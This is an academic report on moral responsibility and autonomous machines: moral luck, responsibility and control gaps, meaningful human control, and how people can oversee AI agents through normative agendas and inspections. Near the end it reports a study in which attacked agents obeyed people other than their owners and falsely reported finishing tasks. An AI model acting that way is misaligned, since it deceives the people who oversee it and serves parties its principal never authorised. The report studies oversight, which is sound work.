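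These rules show that a society can hold people liable for things they didn't control, but not that those people deserve blame. Lawmakers have other reasons for such rules, such as making sure victims are compensated and encouraging employers to reduce risks. The law is also a poor guide to moral luck. In the United States, murder generally carries a heavier punishment than attempted murder, even if the shot missed only because the intended victim tripped. But the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for American states, recommends the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crime.

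### Control without blame

A person can have control over an outcome without being to blame for it if they have an excuse, a justification or an exemption. Dan ruined the surprise when he talked to Kevin about the party beforehand, but he had an excuse, because nobody had told him it was a surprise party. A paramedic who smashes a window to reach a man having a heart attack has a justification, though she is still answerable to the homeowner for the damage.

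A child who is exempt from blame can have more control than an adult who is to blame. Suppose a three-year-old is very good at steering a radio-controlled car and keeps driving it into the cat. He would stop if offered ice cream, but not for the cat's sake. His uncle also tries to hit the cat with the car, but usually misses. By Shepherd's measure, the boy has more control than his uncle over whether the car hits the cat, but only the uncle is to blame for hitting it. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, the boy has causal control but not enough moral control.

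### Four combinations

We can sort the cases by whether someone had control and whether she is responsible.

| | Responsible | Not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | A gunman who kills the man he aims at | A three-year-old who drives a toy car into the cat |
| **No control** | A man who is senselessly angry with his brother | A woman who steps on someone's toes because she was pushed |

Those who accept the control principle think that no one is responsible for something without having direct or indirect control over it. They would say that the angry man had control if he could have learned to control his temper, and that he isn't responsible if he couldn't. Drunk Dan is responsible and fits the principle because he had indirect control. Adams and Smith think that people like the angry man are responsible without having control, unless being responsive to reasons is enough for control.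 Kiener would say the same of the faultless lorry driver, provided that "responsible" means answerable, but doesn't claim that the driver is blameworthy.

Moore rejects the control principle, but he can explain why results matter without claiming that people are responsible for what they don't control. In the ordinary sense of "control", the reckless driver who killed the child had control over the death and is responsible for it. Moore disagrees with Zimmerman about whether that driver is more blameworthy than the one who got home. If Nagel's argument is right and nobody has the kind of control that the principle requires, anyone who still accepts the principle must conclude that nobody is responsible.

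If "responsible" means blameworthy, hardly anyone thinks the top-right cell is empty. But if "control" means moral control, which includes the relevant knowledge, the three-year-old and the Dan who ruined the surprise both lack it and move to the bottom-right cell. If "responsible" means answerable, the paramedic moves to the top-left cell. Someone who uses both words in these ways could therefore think the top-right cell is empty without disagreeing with anyone about who is to blame.

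## Whether autonomous machines leave a gap in responsibility or in control

According to the control principle, nobody is to blame for a harm that nobody controlled, directly or indirectly. Most people accept this about earthquakes, but it is harder to accept when the harm comes from a machine that people designed, sold and switched on.

Suppose the hospital replaces its infusion pumps with a new model that chooses the morphine dose itself. The pump measures each patient's pulse and breathing and adjusts its own rules as it treats more people. One night it gives a man with a rare combination of illnesses far too much morphine, and he dies. The manufacturer tested the pump thoroughly but could not have predicted this dose, and the nurse followed the instructions.

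In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would make such cases, which he called responsibility gaps, increasingly common. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, quote his explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. In his view, such a weapon is autonomous enough to clear its developers and commanders of responsibility, but not enough to be responsible itself. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows.

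1. The machine works out for itself what to do, so neither its makers nor its users can control or predict what it does.
2. People are to blame only for what they can control and foresee.
3. So no maker or user is to blame for the harm.
4. The machine is not a fit target of blame either, because it can't respond to moral reasons.
5. So nobody is to blame, although it seems that somebody should be.

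Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, because some tasks are too complicated for conventional programs. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke (2025), in *Responsibility before freedom*, point out that Sparrow is less strict about self-driving cars, where he would hold the manufacturers responsible. They reasonably ask why he couldn't hold the makers of weapons responsible too.

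In a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible, which is different from not knowing who is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the second case with someone who steps in chewing gum. Somebody is to blame for dropping the gum, even if the person who stepped in it never finds out who.

### Four things that could be missing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

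- In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame for a harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain to the people affected why things happened as they did.
- In a public accountability gap, officials can't explain to citizens a decision that a public body made with the machine's help.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use the machine don't know what they should do to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the motivation to do it.

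These gaps can occur separately. If the pump's manufacturer had skipped its tests, there would be someone to blame for the death, but the doctor might still be unable to tell the family why the pump gave that dose. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, holds that AI leaves no culpability gap but leaves gaps in accountability and active responsibility. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke would set such distinctions aside at first because they think people mainly want to know whom to blame. The family might want an explanation just as much, but most of the philosophical dispute is about blame.

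### Whether the idea is coherent

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a responsibility gap as a situation in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. By "artificial" they mean made by humans, so a company counts as well as a pump. They argue that the two parts of this definition contradict each other.

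1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. It is impossible to blame any human being for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to do so.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So the first two claims can't both be true.

The argument doesn't quite work as it stands, because the second claim only rules out blaming human beings. If a company is a moral agent and did something wrong, people may be able to blame it even if none of its members is at fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves say that blaming the company then closes the gap. The argument therefore works at most for minimal agents such as the pump, and it also needs the premise that nobody can properly blame the pump.

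The fourth claim rests on the disputable principle that there can be a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. A man who has gambled away his savings seems to have a reason to repay a friend today, although he can't. A defender of the principle could reply that he has a reason only to find the money or to apologise.

Those who believe in responsibility gaps can also avoid the argument by defining them differently. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute under the leading theories and how much our strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. Such a mismatch is coherent, since a theory can conflict with an intuition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that other definitions may be useful, and say they are arguing against the idea of a real shortfall in responsibility. But that leaves open whether the intuition about the pump is right.

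### Why it seems that somebody must be to blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do better when they try to explain the intuition away. Their first point, which they call the no-blame point, is that something can be bad, or even wrong, without anyone being to blame for it. Before concluding that blame is fitting, we have to check for justifications, excuses and exemptions. The pump is exempt because it lacks moral control, and if everyone else took proper care, the death was an accident.

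Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use this point against David Copp's argument about companies. Copp imagines a case in which every member of a company has an excuse or a justification, yet it seems that someone must be to blame. He concludes that the company itself must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that if the company can't respond to moral reasons, it doesn't gain that ability just because people feel strongly that someone is to blame. They also note that Copp's reasoning would make machines moral agents too, unless we had already decided that this was less plausible.

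Even if nobody is directly to blame for a harm, someone may be indirectly to blame because of an earlier failure. Suppose a worker at a plant gets hurt because the safety officers never installed a guard on a machine. The machine's operators have an excuse, since installing guards wasn't their job, but the safety officers are indirectly to blame. A self-driving car has no operators, only enablers such as engineers, manufacturers and regulators. If it hits someone because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame even though they weren't there.

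This also answers the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame. If managers set up a machine to do something wrong so that nobody could blame them, they are to blame for setting it up. Managers may well be to blame too if they have no such plan but are content not to ask what the machine might do, though this would be harder to prove.

A third source of the intuition is a comparison with human beings. Sparrow observes that a person who did what an autonomous weapon did would immediately face a war crimes charge. Johannes Himmelreich builds the comparison into his definition of a responsibility gap, which occurs when a minimal agent does something for which no one is responsible, but for which a human being would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the anthropomorphic mistake. A minimal agent is more like a young child than an adult, and nobody thinks there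 is a responsibility gap when a toddler damages something.

But when a toddler does serious damage, people ask who was looking after him. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier who kills civilians. Few people would blame the child, but most would blame the officer who gave him a gun. So the comparison with children supports the view that someone is indirectly to blame at least as well as the view that nobody is.

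The same work rejects the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. It describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew the risk when he set off. In this report's terms, he had indirect control. Similarly, someone who uses an autonomous car knows that it might hit a cyclist, even if she can't know when or where. The work concedes that there may still be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

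An overdose is a foreseeable harm from a faulty morphine pump, but foreseeing a harm isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. A surgeon knows that a few patients die under anaesthetic, but she isn't to blame when one does if the operation was worth the risk and she took care. Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should fall mainly on people who voluntarily made the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit personally. This would include a hospital manager who bought the pumps to earn a bonus, but not one who bought them only because she expected them to save lives. If she had good reason to expect that, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

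### How much control a machine should have

Whether the manager is to blame seems to depend on whether the pump was safe enough to use. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the discussion should have started with roughly this question. They say an agent has a control gap when its causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or imitate. In an earlier paper, *The risks of autonomous machines*, they measured the shortfall against guidance control instead.

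The definition is a little puzzling, because the pump had full causal control over the dose. But it lacked the right sensitivity to reasons. A good nurse would have reduced the morphine when the man's breathing slowed. The pump's doses should change as they would if it understood why breathing matters, though it doesn't have to understand this.

They hold that how much control an agent should have depends on the risk it poses to others. An agent has a control gap exactly if it poses a greater risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. A drunk driver has a control gap because he can't respond well enough to what is happening on the road, which makes him unacceptably dangerous. A sober driver who wasn't careless but had an accident because the sun shone in her eyes has no control gap, since she posed only the kind of risk that people accept from drivers.

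The gap can therefore exist before anything goes wrong. If the pump would give a fatal dose to anyone with a certain combination of illnesses, it has a control gap from its first day on the ward, even if no such patient arrives for years. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a gap latent until it leads to a mistake.

They also hold that there is a duty of moral control, a duty to avoid or close control gaps. It is a second-order duty, which means a duty to be in a position to meet other duties. A lifeguard, for example, must rescue swimmers in trouble, so she must also stay sober enough to do it. An agent that can bear duties has this one itself, and enablers have it on behalf of the machines and organisations they build, manage or regulate. Enablers who neglect it are directly to blame for the control gap and indirectly to blame for any harm that results.

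Veluwenkamp and Hindriks sometimes write as if artificial agents in general had first-order duties of their own. This can't be right about a pump, since they also hold that only moral agents bear moral responsibilities, and a pump isn't a moral agent. It would be better to say that the manufacturer must make the pump act as a responsible nurse would.

A control gap in an organisation can excuse the people doing the work from blame. If bad management leaves nurses short of supplies and under too much pressure, they may make mistakes they couldn't reasonably have avoided. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that when managers are to blame and the people working under them are not, that is some evidence of a control gap.

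### Four ways to close the gap

Enablers can close a control gap by giving the agent more control or by reducing the control it needs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two methods of each kind. The examples below apply them to the pump and the hospital.

| Method | The pump | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Build a pump that recognises a patient's suffering as a reason and acts on it | Let moral objections from staff change what the hospital does |
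| Human control | Show the nurse the next dose and the reason for it in time for her to change it | Arrange people's roles so that a warning reaches someone who can act on it |
| Safety engineering | Fit a valve that limits the hourly dose, and keep an antidote by the bed | Lock the drug menu until a second person enters a code |
| Social control | Allow the pump only on wards where staff watch patients continuously | Make the hospital's licence depend on outside inspections |

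A machine with moral agency could be blamed for harm, but it wouldn't necessarily be safer, since a drunk driver is a moral agent too. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wonder in a footnote whether a machine with full moral agency might also suffer from weakness of will, or have a bad will. List proposes allowing machines in high-stakes settings only if they, or at least their legal representatives, can bear responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that finding a legal representative to hold responsible does nothing about the shortfall in control.

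Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed meaningful human control, with its conditions of tracking and tracing, as a way to close responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use it to close control gaps instead. Meaningful human control suits machines that still have operators, and in 2024 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks thought that few if any machines were fully autonomous.

Safety engineering and social control don't make the agent more sensitive to reasons. A pump that can't deliver more than a safe amount doesn't need to judge doses as well as one that can. Some safety barriers, such as a limit in a bank's software on how much a trader can stake, prevent a harmful event. Others, such as backup generators in a power cut, reduce the damage afterwards. Social control includes rules about where an agent may operate, such as one that keeps drones away from built-up areas.

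### Is a control gap just a danger?

If an agent has a control gap exactly when it is unacceptably dangerous, it isn't obvious why we need the new term. We could just say that the pump is too dangerous to use.

A machine can be unacceptably dangerous even if it responds well to reasons. Suppose a drug pump always chooses the right dose but has a battery that sometimes catches fire. Because the pump is unacceptably dangerous, it has a control gap by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's test, yet responding better to reasons wouldn't make it safer. It would be more useful to say that an agent has a control gap when it is unacceptably dangerous because it doesn't respond well enough to reasons. An investigator who found a control gap would then know to look for the reasons the agent missed, and to ask whether people could make it respond to them or keep it away from situations where they matter.

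This reasoning may also be circular. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if an accident is blameless, the risk behind it was acceptable. But we want to know whether the risk was acceptable to decide whether anyone is to blame. We need a separate way of judging risks, such as comparing the pump with the available alternatives and asking whether patients could reasonably object to it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also seem to link risk and blame too closely. Suppose the pump kills one patient in 500 because of an interaction between two illnesses that no test at the time could have revealed. That risk is unacceptable, so the pump has a control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to a failure by its enablers, but here innocent ignorance excuses the manufacturer and the hospital. They would be to blame only if they kept the pump in use after learning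 what it did.

### Safer than a nurse, but still at fault

MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke object that a low level of risk doesn't turn a wrong into an accident. If an employee makes far fewer mistakes than average and then does something wrong, her good record doesn't excuse it. They also think the control-gap view implies that a machine is acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

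Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that they aren't committed to this, because machines may have to meet a higher standard than people. We forgive people for getting tired, which machines don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses using the old pumps give one patient in 20,000 a dangerous dose, and the new pump does so for one in 50,000. The new pump may still be unacceptable if engineers could easily improve that to one in 200,000.

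This reply doesn't address the example of the employee. A pump could meet even the higher standard although an engineer had carelessly ignored a warning about one rare illness. If a patient with that illness died, the engineer would be to blame, however safe the pump was on average. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accept this, since the point about indirect blame is that we should look for such negligence. But it means that someone involved may still be to blame even when the overall risk was acceptable.

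MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke would hold the user responsible instead. They argue that anyone who has the right to act freely must respect the same right in others and accept blame for violating it. A machine can't do this, so it has no such right and acts only on the right its user lends it. By "user" they mean whoever chose the machine for some purpose, so if a driverless taxi crashes, the taxi company is responsible, not the passenger. Manufacturers are responsible if they were negligent, or if they sold a car as driverless when it needed an alert driver.

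They compare the user to someone who helps an old man load a sofa into his car and later learns that the man was stealing it. The helper meant no harm and wasn't careless, but they think he is responsible in a limited way for an unintentional wrong. Most people would probably say he should explain himself and help get the sofa back, but isn't to blame. If so, the comparison supports making users answerable, and perhaps liable for compensation, but doesn't show that they are to blame.

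### When many people have to answer

Kiener thinks the problem when an AI system causes harm is that too many people are responsible. He imagines a fatal accident involving a self-driving vehicle. Engineers wrote the software that steered it, testers simulated unusual conditions, and compliance officers checked the vehicle against standards. Designers decided how many alerts the person inside would get, and that person was more or less attentive to them. On Kiener's account of strict answerability, many of these people must answer for the accident because they helped cause it, even if none was at fault. He calls this responsibility abundance and thinks the challenge is how to deal with it in practice.

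How many people are answerable depends on how broadly we count causes. A tester whose report led the company to release the vehicle helped to bring about the accident, but it is harder to say this of a tester whose report nobody read. Still, Kiener is surely right that several people would usually owe the family an answer. They could owe one even if nobody is to blame. The family might still not get a good explanation, since each person might truthfully describe her own small part without anyone being able to say why the vehicle crashed.

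Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. In his earlier paper with Hindriks, he had set aside difficulties in identifying who is to blame as a different problem from the one the term "responsibility gap" was meant to capture.

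The hospital could have either problem without the other. If the pump's records don't show whether a bad dose came from a faulty sensor or from the software, someone may be to blame, but nobody can tell who. Control could be misaligned if the nurse can see that a patient is barely breathing but can't override the pump, while the pharmacist can override it but can't see the patient. Better records would help with the first problem but not the second, so it is useful to name them separately.

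### Whether any gap remains

Some writers still treat the gap as real. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an AI agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. But hardly anyone has complete control over anything, and the difficulty of blaming one person doesn't show that nobody is to blame. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) instead calls the gap a mirage. It argues that AI systems based on optimisation can't bear any responsibility, so all of it falls on the people who design, deploy and operate them. This assumes that there is always some responsibility to bear, which is false if some harms are nobody's fault.

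*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an autonomous agent might keep operating after its owner dies, which is a better candidate for a real gap. People could still blame the owner for not arranging to shut it down. But he can't answer for what it does now, and unless someone takes over his duties, nobody has the job of stopping it. That would be a gap in answerability and active responsibility, even if not in blame.

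Others doubt that a gap would matter much. According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), John Danaher argues that gaps are sometimes desirable because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that we can achieve the main purposes of blame in other ways. Engineers can prevent a repeat by repairing the machine, and a funeral can affirm the worth of someone who died. Repairs seem to matter more than blame for preventing harm. But if a family suspects that somebody was careless, a funeral is a poor substitute for finding out what happened.

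Oimann and Tollon think that much of the debate about responsibility gaps repeats an older dispute about responsibility. Some philosophers hold that whether a person is responsible depends on facts about her, such as how much control she had, and that our reactions should follow those facts. Others, influenced by P. F. Strawson, hold that our practices of blaming and resenting settle who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found that every author they examined who believes in responsibility gaps takes the first view. Those who take the second view can allow that our practices adapt to new machines, so they see no gap.

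If practices settle what counts as responsible, one might worry that a pump would become responsible once enough people resented it. The usual answer is that the resentment must also be fitting. But it is hard to explain why resenting a pump isn't fitting without mentioning what the pump can't do, and that explanation relies on the kind of facts the first view starts from.

The old dispute also can't explain every disagreement about machines. Although Sparrow believes in responsibility gaps and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks don't, all three base responsibility on what an agent is able to do. They disagree about whether people who can't control a machine once it is running had enough control beforehand. For the pump, the answer depends on what the manufacturer could have tested, what the hospital knew when it bought the pump, and whether anyone could have limited the dose.

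## Standards for human control over an AI system

Suppose the hospital wants to keep the pump that chooses its own doses, as long as a person stays in control of it. Putting a nurse beside it with a stop button isn't enough if she only presses the button when a red light comes on, without knowing what the light means, because a wire from the light to the button could do the same thing.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call what this nurse lacks "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their two conditions, tracking and tracing, to provide one.

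### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The number of software layers between a person and the final effect does not matter.

A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that others may fairly hold those effects against her.

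Both conditions adapt guidance control, which a person has over an action when the action comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the mechanism. When a commander sends out an armed drone, the mechanism includes the drone's cameras and software as well as her deliberation. Tracking replaces the requirement that the mechanism respond to reasons, and tracing replaces the requirement that it be the agent's own. The whole arrangement of people and machines has to respond to moral reasons, so the drone itself doesn't have to understand morality.

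The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. Similarly, a machine that tells wolves from huskies must still get the answer right when the surroundings change. One that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss did well on photographs, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. Suppose an engineer who knows about this flaw fits the software to a farm gate, which should open for dogs and stay shut for wolves, and he accepts that any dead sheep will be his fault. The gate opens for wolves in summer, when there is no snow, and shuts out dogs in winter. It fails the tracking condition but meets the tracing condition, because the engineer understands how the gate works and that he is responsible for what it does.

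The pump could have the opposite problem. Suppose it works on an adult ward, where it lowers the dose whenever a good nurse would. Its engineers know it would be unsafe for children, but they think the hospital is responsible for what happens on wards. The head nurse accepts responsibility for every dose, but she believes the pump is safe for anybody. The pump tracks the right reasons on that ward, but it fails the tracing condition because nobody both knows its limits and feels responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it.

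Whether a device tracks the facts can also depend on who is using it. A fuel gauge that always reads ten percent too high is good enough for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who haven't been told.

Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, think a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they choose the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone close by at the last moment, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. His list includes its accuracy, whether civilians are nearby, whether it can operate lawfully there, whether her staff could switch it off at once and whether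 the enemy could tamper with it. She may be unable to assess all this even if a procedure requires her to.

### Braking now and arriving home safely

A car may steer right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, go home, or get an early night before work. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges such reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to what the machine does, such as the driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and further off, such as her plan to arrive home safely. Norms and values are at the far end of the scale, including those that a government expresses through traffic law.

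Only the order on the scale matters. A rover on Mars might turn about fourteen minutes after someone on Earth decides to steer it away from a crater, but that decision is still the most proximal reason for the turn.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to cars that either the driver or the software can steer. In 2016 a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the crash killed the driver. The company argued that he had not been monitoring the car properly, although it had warned him several times to take the wheel.

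The Tesla responded well to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had pressed the brake. That is enough in an ordinary car, because the driver works out which movements will get him home. But this driver had left that job to the car, which did not do it reliably. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it didn't adapt when he failed to respond to its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the car could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

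That would have served his plan to arrive safely, but perhaps not his plan to arrive on time. The scale shows which of two reasons is more distal, but not which should take priority or what the car should do when the driver's reasons conflict with those of other people on the road.

### Whose reasons, and which ones

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should follow. They require only that the reasons be human ones, and they think people must decide case by case whether the system should follow its user, its designer or a legislator. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions, but probably not one driver's eccentric view of those conventions.

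Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found a further ambiguity, because the word "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. Alida, for example, takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If it isn't going to rain, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Either kind can be proximal or distal.

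Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons. On accounts such as Fischer and Ravizza's, a person driven by addiction lacks control even though she has plenty of motivating reasons, including a powerful desire for the drug, because she can't respond to the facts that count against taking it. So if meaningful human control gets its appeal from these accounts, it has to be about normative reasons too. Tracking normative reasons is also the better design rule. If a driver means to change lanes and hasn't seen the motorcycle beside him, the car should respond to the motorcycle rather than to his intention.

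Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest using tracking to learn who controls a system, by asking whose reasons it responds to. But Veluwenkamp points out that on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every normative reason is agent-neutral, meaning it is a reason for everyone. On these theories, the danger to a motorcyclist is as much a reason for a car's designer as for its driver. If the car swerves because of that danger, it is responding equally to the designer's reasons and the driver's, so we can't tell from this which of them is responsible.

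He sees three possible solutions. One is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting some popular moral theories. Another is to return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, and find other support for the account. The third, which he prefers, is to assign responsibility using tracing instead of tracking.

To keep a role for tracking in assigning responsibility, Baum and colleagues reply that a reason can belong to someone because of her job. For example, a university's confidentiality rule binds a professor as a member of that university, so a system that follows the rule on her behalf is tracking her reasons. This doesn't quite work, because two professors in the same department share many duties, and a system that respects those duties could belong to either. To find out which professor is responsible, we would ask who set up the system and who was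 in a position to understand it, which are questions about tracing.

Leaving responsibility to tracing also helps with an awkward case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. They say that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If tracking is about normative reasons, the weapon fails the condition, because the facts that count against the attack don't affect what it does. On either view, she is clearly to blame, because she planned the attack and understood what the weapon would do. Whether a system responds to the right reasons therefore seems to be a separate question from who is responsible for what it does.

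### What an overseer needs

Tracing requires someone in the chain who understands the system. A person whose job is to intervene while it is running needs more than this understanding. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) hold that such a person is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

- Causal power: she can influence the system in the ways her task requires. A nurse who can see the next dose but can't change it lacks this.
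- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the system, the state it is in, what she could do about it and what would happen if she did.
- Self-control: she can act on her own judgement and keep her attention on the task. A nurse at the end of a double shift may not be able to.
- Fitting intentions: she means to do what her role requires. A nurse who only wants a quiet night doesn't.

How much power and knowledge an overseer needs depends on the setting. An overseer who has a seizure can fail more than one condition at once, while a nurse whose stop button is broken has lost only her causal power.

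Fitting intentions are an unusual requirement because a person can have control without them. A callous pharmacist has control by Shepherd's measure, but she would be useless as an overseer. A hospital could therefore give someone full control of the pump and get no effective oversight from her.

We know more about why overseers fall short than about how often they do. It is difficult to watch a machine that is nearly always right, and Baum and colleagues cite research showing that attention drifts and people get used to warning signs. If 99 of every 100 alarms from the pump are false, a nurse who ignores them all will almost always be right, and she will learn from experience that ignoring them works.

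*Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice about what to do felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This suggests that a person can oversee a system and still feel, perhaps correctly, that the result has little to do with her. But the study examined how people saw their own position, so it doesn't show how many overseers in hospitals or control rooms lack a meaningful choice.

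Giving overseers a stop button is easier than designing for the right intentions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, concede that a designer may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions. They suggest that overseers are more likely to have the right intentions if their work is satisfying and lets them see that their contribution matters.

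### Control exercised in advance

An overseer who has everything on the list may still be unable to keep up with an AI agent, a system that carries out long series of actions by itself. Baum and colleagues describe a secretary agent that works for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and turns down minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handled 40 an hour for eight hours and she took half a minute to check each, she would spend two hours and forty minutes a day checking, and might as well answer many of the messages herself.

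She could instead check a summary every so often, but this may miss what matters. Suppose each of the agent's refusals last week was reasonable, because the slot was taken or the topic was minor, but most of the people it turned away were her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising them a central part of her job and would be dismayed to learn of the pattern, but no single refusal would have revealed it.

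Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise much of her control before the agent starts, by writing what they call a normative agenda. The agenda has four kinds of content.

- Purposes: what the agent should pursue, and what comes first when purposes conflict.
- Authorisation boundaries: what it may and may not do. It might be free to arrange meetings but not to send out unpublished manuscripts.
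- Considerations: reasons to weigh when no rule settles the matter, such as the importance of supervising students.
- Escalation triggers: conditions under which it must stop and ask her, such as a request unlike any it has seen, or a third refusal to the same student.

The agent then works without her approving each step. Afterwards she inspects what it did over many actions, revises the agenda and lets it continue. The triggers bring her back in while it is working, so this arrangement supplements ordinary oversight.

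Managers have long worked in a similar way, setting goals beforehand and judging the results afterwards. But a human secretary picks up a lot that nobody tells him, and his employer can ask whether he sees why something matters. An AI agent may never have learned what the group takes for granted, so the professor has to write down much more. She won't think of everything the first time, and may not realize she should have mentioned students until she sees how many the agent has turned away.

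She also can't reduce it all to fixed rules. The agent may normally turn down unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator, and there will always be another exception she hasn't thought of. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to state reasons that other reasons can outweigh.

With an agenda like this, the professor has little control over any particular reply, but she may have a good deal of indirect control over the pattern of replies, which is what she mainly cares about. Baum and colleagues present this as a way of closing a control gap and identify four points at which it can fail.

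| Failure | The students' requests | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never writes that supervising students matters | The professor |
| Translation | She writes it, but the software turns it into a filter for the word "supervision", which few students use | The provider of the agent |
| Compliance | The software represents her instruction correctly, but the agent turns the students away anyway | The provider |
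| Inspection | The records show the pattern, but she doesn't read them | The professor, or the provider if nobody could have read them |

In practice it may be hard to tell whether an agent misread an instruction or ignored it. The difference matters little to the professor, since the provider has to answer in either case, but the engineers who repair the agent will want to know. If a confidential draft gets out without any of the four failures, Baum and colleagues think the professor still owes an explanation, because they accept Kiener's strict answerability.

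### Whether this is an illusion of control

An agenda, a schedule of inspections and a file of revisions look like control even if the agent would behave the same way without them. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and admit that their proposal does not rule out such an illusion. They claim only that it would be easier to detect. A real agenda includes reasons, while a sham one tends to be a list of boxes to tick, and a real inspection covers patterns over many actions. The professor remains answerable whether or not the paperwork is in order.

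The last of these points is no evidence that she had control, because on their view she is answerable regardless of fault. The other two are more useful, but a conscientious person could write a thoughtful agenda for an agent that ignores it.

A better test is whether the agent tracks the agenda, which means that changing the agenda should change what the agent does. The professor could give a copy of the agent last week's messages, once with the instruction about students and once without it, and compare the refusals. If they are the same, the instruction has no effect. She could also test her inspections by asking a colleague to plant a few bad decisions in the records and seeing whether she finds them. Neither test takes long, and if the arrangement failed both, she would not have real control over the agent, however good the documents looked.

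Present-day agents might well do badly. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers attacked agents in live use and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. An inspector who relies on the agent's account would miss these false reports, so the professor should check the mail server's record of what the agent sent. Another study they cite found that language models handle clearly presented moral problems well but struggle to pick out what matters from a lot of irrelevant detail. That is a problem for escalation triggers, which often depend on the agent noticing that a case is unusual.

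Timing also limits this kind of control, because inspection comes after the event. The professor can apologise to a student and offer another appointment, but she can't recall a manuscript that has reached a rival group. So she can reasonably leave small, reversible decisions to the agenda and later inspection, but she needs a firm block or a trigger for anything she couldn't undo.

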